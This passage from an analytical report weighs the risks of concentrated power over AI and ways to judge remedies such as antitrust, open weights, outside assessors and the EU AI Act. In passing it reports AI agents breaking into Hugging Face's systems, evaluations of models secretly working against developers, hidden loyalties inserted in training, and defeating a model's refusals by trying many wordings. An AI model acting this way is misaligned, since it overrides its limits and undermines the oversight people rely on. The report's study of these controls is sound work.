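One way to gain such dominance is to outgrow everyone else. Suppose a company with 1% of the world's output, which is more than any company has today, grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 3%. It would have half of the world's output after about 12 years and 99% after about 24. This calculation assumes that throughout that period no rival copies the company's technology, no government takes it over and it never runs short of anything it needs. The outcome is therefore far less likely than the arithmetic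 makes it look.

Claims that power has become irreversible are also very hard to check. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year would have about an 8% chance of lasting 50 years, while one with a 0.1% annual chance would have a 95% chance. But the weaker regime would still survive its first three years 86% of the time, and the stronger one almost always would, so three years of survival would barely help an observer tell them apart. Early on, whether there are still ways to reverse a regime's power is better evidence than how long it has lasted.

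### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the Delphi study of 272 experts and 24 AI risks. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments added no new safeguards, and again assuming that they took practical, cost-effective steps. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

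| Risk | Severity without new safeguards (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth, but it scored only 0.02 points below the top three, so its exact rank means little. When all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

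The 18% figure includes outcomes less severe than permanent rule by a few. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or harm on the scale of a civilisation, and its definition of power centralisation included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A costly but temporary monopoly could therefore qualify. The 95% interval runs from 12.1% to 24.8% and covers only the uncertainty in the panel's average.

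The panel may also have been unusually worried. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part, and others volunteered. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. They add that the experts disagreed more about risks such as power centralisation, which have no historical record to base an estimate on.

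The experts rated centralisation and competition between developers as equally severe risks, although reducing one could increase the other. They expected practical safeguards to cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition by more than half, but to cut the chance of one from centralisation by only about two fifths. One expert attributed the difference to the organisations developing AI often being the best placed to capture its benefits.

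### Why concentration might be less dangerous

A single developer would face no competitive pressure to skip safety tests, and a few developers could reach an agreement more easily than many. If each had a 95% chance of keeping a promise to test its models, two would both keep it about 90% of the time, but ten would all keep it only 60% of the time. A few developers could also fix prices more easily. 80,000 Hours warns that competing to become the only remaining developer could lead each of them to take greater risks.

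Wide access to AI has its own dangers. If one user in 100,000 would try to make a biological weapon with a model that could help, releasing the model to ten million people would give it to about 100 such users, while limiting it to 50 vetted organisations would probably give it to none. But whoever chooses the organisations gains power over who can benefit from the model. The Commerce Secretary gained this power when he reduced the risk of misuse by approving a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5.

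If power became very concentrated, any benefits to everyone else would depend on the ruler's goodwill, and nobody could do anything if that goodwill ended. Some people think it could still turn out well, because AI might make everyone rich and a ruler who was certain of staying in power would have less reason to silence critics.

A more basic objection is that measuring concentration doesn't by itself show how it could lead to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a hazard has to cause real effects, spread, defeat attempts to stop it and then prevent recovery, and that each step needs its own evidence. For example, handing decisions to AI does not amount to permanent disempowerment if people can still take those decisions back or replace the system. The objection is fair to raise against anyone who goes straight from Nvidia's market share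 to a warning of tyranny. But it doesn't show that concentration is safe, because when only one step is missing, a single further change may be enough to supply it.

Institutions may also slow AI's effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expected the largest economic and social changes to take decades, with people and organisations staying in control. They warned that if AI behaved like earlier technologies, whose problems included inequality, drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse.

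In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace of change. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it harder for one developer to pull far ahead. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

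Slow adoption of AI is a stronger objection to gradual disempowerment than to a coup. Replacing most workers requires changes in thousands of organisations, any of which can delay, but a coup might need only one army to adopt AI quickly. Institutions also adopt AI at different speeds. If companies and armed forces took months while courts and legislatures took years, slow adoption could weaken the institutions that are supposed to restrain the others.

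## Judging whether a remedy is adequate

Proposals for limiting concentrated power over AI range from breaking up companies to running a single international project. Most reduce one actor's power by giving some of it to another, such as a judge, an auditor or a minister, so an assessor has to identify who gains power under each proposal.

### Four questions for any remedy

1. Which power should it reduce? The answer should name who holds the power, over whom, and over which decision. Nobody can check whether a law has "reined in Big Tech", but anyone with the contracts can check whether one cloud company can still cut off two laboratories.
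2. Which indicators should move, by how much and by when? The assessor should write this down before the remedy takes effect, with a forecast of what would happen without it. Standard Oil's market share was already falling before the break-up of 1911, so a further fall would have been weak evidence that the break-up worked.
3. Who gains the power that its present holder loses?
4. Can the people it binds undo it? They might withhold information, amend the rule or remove the overseer.

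A remedy that fails only the fourth question can still do good while the people it binds support it, but it gives little protection if they change their minds.

### Splitting the largest laboratory

In the earlier example, laboratories A, B, C and D have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the compute. A and B rent from the same cloud company, one founder controls B and C, and A, B and C are in the same state. A court that wants to end A's lead could split A into two firms with 20% each. The table compares this split with two other remedies.

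| HHI by | Before | Split A between new owners | Make the founder sell C | Add a public laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 3,000 | 2,200 | 3,000 | 2,530 |
| Cloud supplier | 5,400 | 5,400 | 5,400 | 5,734 |
| Controlling person | 4,200 | 3,400 | 3,000 | 3,502 |
| State | 8,200 | 8,200 | 8,200 | 8,362 |

The split raises the effective number of laboratories from 3.3 to 4.5, as the court wanted. But if both halves keep the same cloud provider, that provider can still cut off 70% of the compute. Moving one half to a new provider would lower the supplier figure to 3,400. The controlling-person figure would stay at 4,200 if whoever controlled A still controlled both halves.

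If the worry is one person setting the behaviour of two laboratories' models, making the founder sell C is the best of the three remedies. It has no effect on the laboratory index, so an assessor who looked only at that row would see no benefit.

The last column shows what happens if a government in the main state sets up a fifth laboratory with a tenth of the new, larger total and rents the compute from the cloud company that already serves A and B. This adds a laboratory but also increases the shares of the biggest supplier and the biggest state. If the new laboratory owned its data centre and were in a third state, the supplier figure would fall to 4,474 and the state figure to 6,742.

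The split could also leave fewer laboratories at the frontier, and none of these indices would show it. Suppose training a leading model takes 25% of the compute. Before the split, A and B could each train one. Afterwards only B could, even though the HHI would have fallen by 800 points.

### Who could undo each proposal

The main proposals differ considerably on the fourth question. The entries describe the usual arrangement in a country like the United States, though a carefully written law or contract could improve several of them.

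| Remedy | Who can withhold information | Who can amend the rule | Who can remove the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust cases | Companies, at the risk of penalties | Legislators, and judges through their rulings | The president, for the officials who bring cases |
| Open weights | Developers, about how they trained the model | Developers, for later models only | Nobody, because there is no overseer |
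| Public compute | The agency and its suppliers | The legislature that pays for it | The government of the day |
| Company trusts and special boards | Executives | Founders, directors or shareholders, depending on the charter | Often the same people |
| Outside assessors | The laboratory | The laboratory, when it negotiates the next contract | The laboratory |
| Disclosure and lobbying rules | Companies and lobbyists, at the risk of penalties | Legislators, some of whom the companies help to elect | The government that appoints the regulator |
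| Approval by several people | Whoever runs the permission system | Executives | Executives |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | The developer, or the agency using the model | Anyone able to retrain it | Anyone able to replace it with another model |
| A single public project | Its leaders | The governments that own it | Those governments, above all the host |

### Antitrust, and separating cloud from models

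Korinek and Vipra make the best case for competition policy. They argue that preventing excessive concentration would keep markets competitive and check the power of whoever controls the most capable systems. Competition policy also has the advantage that a company cannot dismiss the judge who hears its case. Its weak point is the decision to bring a case, because the officials who make that decision answer to a president who may need the company, as AT&T's 1956 settlement showed.

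Separating cloud companies from model developers is a narrower remedy. Google, for example, might favour its own laboratory when chips are scarce, or learn about rivals from how they use its machines. If separation worked, outside laboratories would wait no longer for compute than Google DeepMind does, and an assessor could check this within a year or so. The laboratory HHI would hardly change. But Google DeepMind would have to rent its compute, as OpenAI does. It would be a large customer that could not easily leave, so some power would move from the laboratory to the separated cloud company.

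Neither remedy does much about the physical inputs. Akimitsu argues that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated layers because they are under foreign or state control, and counts graphite processing (an HHI of 8,649) and cobalt refining (6,241) among them. The study also finds that, for every mineral with reported reserves, deposits are spread more widely than refining, so most of the concentration comes from where refineries were built. Governments can reduce it by paying for refineries elsewhere, though a later government could withdraw the funding.

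### Open weights

Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it, whatever its developer or a government later decides. An order like the one in June 2026 could not have withdrawn copies already downloaded. Korinek and Vipra add that making another copy of a trained model costs almost nothing, so a price of zero is best for users, and that researchers can build on a model that is given away.

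Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, reply that openness may not spread power much if the best closed models keep their lead, or if only people with capital can profit from the open ones. Akimitsu cites related work arguing that talk of open models obscures how concentrated the computing power they depend on is. In the four-laboratory example, D could publish all its models without changing the compute figures.

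Openness is also the only proposal on the list that a developer cannot reverse once it has released a model. This makes it strong on the fourth question, but dangerous if the model turns out to help people build weapons. Releasing one model does not commit the developer to releasing later ones. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave its Llama models away partly because it had started late and earned its money from advertising, and its licence excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users. A developer with different business reasons might keep its next model closed.

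### Public compute and collective bargaining

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, worries about the power to decide who may do frontier research. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski proposes a research commons with frontier-scale computing, paid for by governments and philanthropists, and accepts that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories.

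More groups outside the laboratories could therefore probably study models near the frontier, but there would probably be little change in who trains the leading one. The money might not stay with the commons, however. The European AI & Society Fund warns that "sovereign AI" programmes may channel public money into structures that entrench the largest technology companies, as the public laboratory in the table does. Longview Philanthropy favours building more compute in allied democracies so that no single country holds it all. That would lower the state figure, but by less if American companies ran the machines than if the host countries' own companies did.

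Vincent and colleagues prefer to start with data, by having journalists, researchers and artists bargain as groups over the use of their work in AI, through intermediaries they trust. The indicators to watch would be how much of the information a laboratory needs comes from groups that could jointly withhold it, and how long it would take to replace. Such groups might need an exemption from the antitrust laws that other people hope to use against AI companies. The groups could also become powerful gatekeepers, and the richest laboratories could most easily afford their fees.

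### Trusts, boards and promises

A trust or special board can start work without waiting for a legislature, and can give people with no financial stake the power to overrule those who have one. How long it keeps that power depends on the charter. Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to overrule its trust if they act together. OpenAI's safety committee looks somewhat harder to remove in one respect, because its power to halt a release comes from an agreement with California's attorney general, which the company could not change alone.

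Ordinary company policies are much easier to amend. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had removed the promise. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old approach and that its current policy set thresholds for the fourth level, though without the detailed warning signs it had first promised. The new policy may well have been better, but Anthropic could make the change by itself, and readers had to open a marked-up copy of the document to find it.

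The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a similar promise on a larger scale. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company each agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

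The power at issue is each company's ability to be the only judge of its own safety work. An external auditor who was free to report could reduce that power. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the Accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories are to meet regularly and set the standards themselves. Two of the largest cloud companies are also outside the Accord, since Microsoft's leaders and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

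On 3 December the White House announced deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the full list). The auditors will therefore begin work up to a month before they have a minimum standard to audit against.

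Because the Accord sets deadlines, it is easier to check than most voluntary promises. In January an assessor can look up which of the six companies have named an auditor, who pays the auditor, and whether it may publish without permission. But all six could meet every deadline without anyone outside management gaining the power to stop a release.

### Assessors inside the laboratory

Outside assessors are meant to reduce a developer's power to decide what everyone else knows about its models. In October 2026 Anthropic gave office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk teams to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's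 findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these publicly but may not reveal what they covered. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing biological and chemical risks, has less access and needs the company's approval to publish.

A separate METR review, which began in August, illustrates how such access can inform the public. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

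But the public could not check METR's conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful for supporting them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the details would be commercially damaging and would show others how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but a company with something to hide could also give it, and an outside reader cannot tell whether it is the real one.

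OpenAI has tighter arrangements with outside evaluators. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and in September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

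Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI responds that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

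Who chooses the interviewees can affect whether an assessor discovers a hidden change to a model. Suppose three of a laboratory's 60 engineers know about such a change. An assessor who interviews ten engineers at random has a 43% chance of speaking to at least one of the three, and 20 interviews raise the chance to 71%. If the laboratory picks the interviewees, the chance could be zero.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism. Financial dependence can also be less obvious. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from laboratories, but they give it access to their models and free use of them for research, so it would lose some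 of this support if a laboratory stopped cooperating.

It would help if someone other than the laboratory chose the assessor and if the contract ran for a fixed term. A third party could also read the unredacted report and say whether the redactions were justified. If that third party were a government, it would learn a great deal about every laboratory, and that knowledge would also be a source of power.

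### Disclosure and lobbying rules

Rules that make companies publish their contracts, safety results and political spending would improve nearly every measurement method, at low cost. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from June, groups transparency with independent verification and whistleblower protection. That combination makes sense given METR's finding about Anthropic's risk report, because a published figure is more useful if someone else can check it and an employee can safely say that it is wrong.

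Lawsuits can also force disclosure. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo interviews, but it has much less say over whom a court orders to testify.

Limits on lobbying would aim to reduce companies' power over legislators. In the United States the constitution protects most political spending by companies, so the realistic option is to require more disclosure. Reported spending would then probably rise because companies would have to declare money they already spend, and that rise would not in itself mean their influence had grown. Vincent and colleagues doubt that ordinary regulation can go far enough against laboratories with so much political capital. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has more confidence in organised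 workers and local campaigns, and points to activists in the Netherlands and Chile whose opposition led to pauses in data-centre construction. Such campaigns have real power over a local decision, but a company can often build somewhere else.

### Several approvals, and machines that refuse

Requiring two people to approve any change to a model's training takes few resources and is easy to understand. Suppose 20 engineers can make these changes and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to insert a hidden loyalty. If one person can act alone, the chance that at least one is willing is 18%. If two must cooperate, the chance that at least two are willing is 1.7%.

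These figures depend on the engineers deciding independently, which they would not do if a chief executive could order both to sign. The American military has long required at least two people to handle or launch nuclear weapons, but the president can order a launch alone. The rule protects against a rogue officer but does not constrain the most powerful person. An assessor should ask who can suspend the rule, and whether the second approver is a person who understands the change or an AI system that the first approver controls.

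AI systems that refuse unlawful orders could partly replace the refusals by soldiers and officials that have stopped past leaders. Longview Philanthropy calls this a minimum defence and lists hard cases. A model might receive an order that looks valid but that it predicts a court will later strike down, or one that is legal domestically but would cause mass harm or help someone concentrate power. A model that refuses too little gives no protection, but one that refuses whenever it predicts a court would disapprove would be acting as a judge, and its developer would influence its rulings.

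A model's refusal is also less robust than refusal by many people. If a model refuses an unlawful order 99% of the time, and each new wording is an independent attempt, someone who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works. That wording might then work on every copy of the model, whereas an officer who persuades one soldier still has to persuade the next.

It would also help to know that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. Longview suggests computing a digital fingerprint of a model's weights and comparing it with an independent register. This would make it harder for a laboratory to change a model secretly, but Longview warns that a state could use the same system to control what developers train.

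### Governments as overseers

The voluntary American system of pre-release access addresses a developer's power to release a dangerous model that no one else has examined. Trump's June 2026 order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the president postponed signing that draft after the industry objected. The companies that the system was meant to constrain thus helped to weaken it.

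Some of the power passes to officials, and the public can see little of how they use it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president on 9 September to publish the secret framework. The developer can withhold information from the government, which can in turn withhold information from everyone else. The president can rewrite or end the system with a signature, and he abolished a similar review 17 months before introducing this one. After the export-control order that same June, a developer may doubt how voluntary its participation is.

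Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models or appoint experts to do so, and restrict their sale. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion for hiding information. Developers cannot dismiss the Commission, and amending the Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

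The Act is therefore stronger than the Accord on the fourth question, but it has gaps. It largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer might keep its most capable system for internal use, out of the Commission's reach. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. They propose a common description of the different kinds of access, which would at least let people compare what different laboratories offer. The Commission also can't stop a developer from training a model in California, though it can keep that model out of Europe. The Act will probably change what developers document and sell in Europe much more than what they build.

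### A single public project

Some people would go further and put frontier development in one publicly controlled project, national or international. Supporters can argue that a single project would have no domestic rival to compete with, that inspectors would have only one place to watch, and that its leaders would answer to voters instead of shareholders.

With a single project, the laboratory HHI would be 10,000. The case for such a project therefore depends entirely on its internal checks, which an assessor can examine as they would a laboratory's. Longview Philanthropy worries that a sudden shock might lead countries to nationalise AI development, and wants alternatives that provide security without the risk of concentrated power.

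An international project would add governments that could block one another. Suppose five states run it and a decision to train a larger model needs four votes, so that any two can stop it. If all the machines are in one state, its government could seize them and ignore the others' votes. Placing the data centres in several states, with no one site able to run the best model alone, would reduce this danger but also reduce speed. Getting states to join would also be hard. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the plan failed because the Americans and Soviets could not agree on who should give up what first.

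### More competitors or central control

Adding competitors weakens any one company's power over its customers and gives staff and governments alternatives, but it may also increase the pressure to skip tests. Central control could remove that pressure, but it could also make the project far more valuable to seize.

Whether central control would slow the race depends on who is in control. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for all frontier laboratories to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Expressing support is easy, and Anthropic was accelerating at the time. Still, the companies in the race were more willing to talk about slowing down than the government most likely to run a national project.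 The Trump administration's AI plan describes a race for "global dominance" that America should win, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). A national project with that aim might end the race between companies but intensify the race between states.

A regulator could instead keep several developers and hold them all to the same pace. This might provide much of the benefit of both approaches, but it would require an official with the power to stop every laboratory at once, which brings back the problem of five equal laboratories and one official.

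Some invented numbers illustrate the conflict. Suppose five laboratories are racing and each has an independent 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophic accident by cutting corners. The chance that at least one does so is 9.6%. A single, slower project might cut this to 1%. Suppose also that the yearly chance of somebody using AI to seize power is 0.5% with five laboratories and 3% with one project. The single project lowers the risk of an accident by 8.6 percentage points and raises the risk of a seizure of power by 2.5. On these figures it is the better choice unless a seizure of power would be more than about 3.4 times as bad as an accident.

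Measurement can improve the probability estimates. For the risk from racing, the useful indicators are how long developers test their models before release, whether they shorten testing when a rival is close, and how far ahead the leading developer is. For the risk of seizure, the useful indicators are how many people's cooperation a project's leader needs, how many independent bodies could stop the project, and how long anyone outside it would need to catch up. An assessor could report these figures together with the break-even ratio, but no indicator can settle whether the true ratio is above or below 3.4. Two people might accept every estimate and still choose differently because they disagree about whether a lasting loss of political freedom is far worse than a disaster people could recover from.
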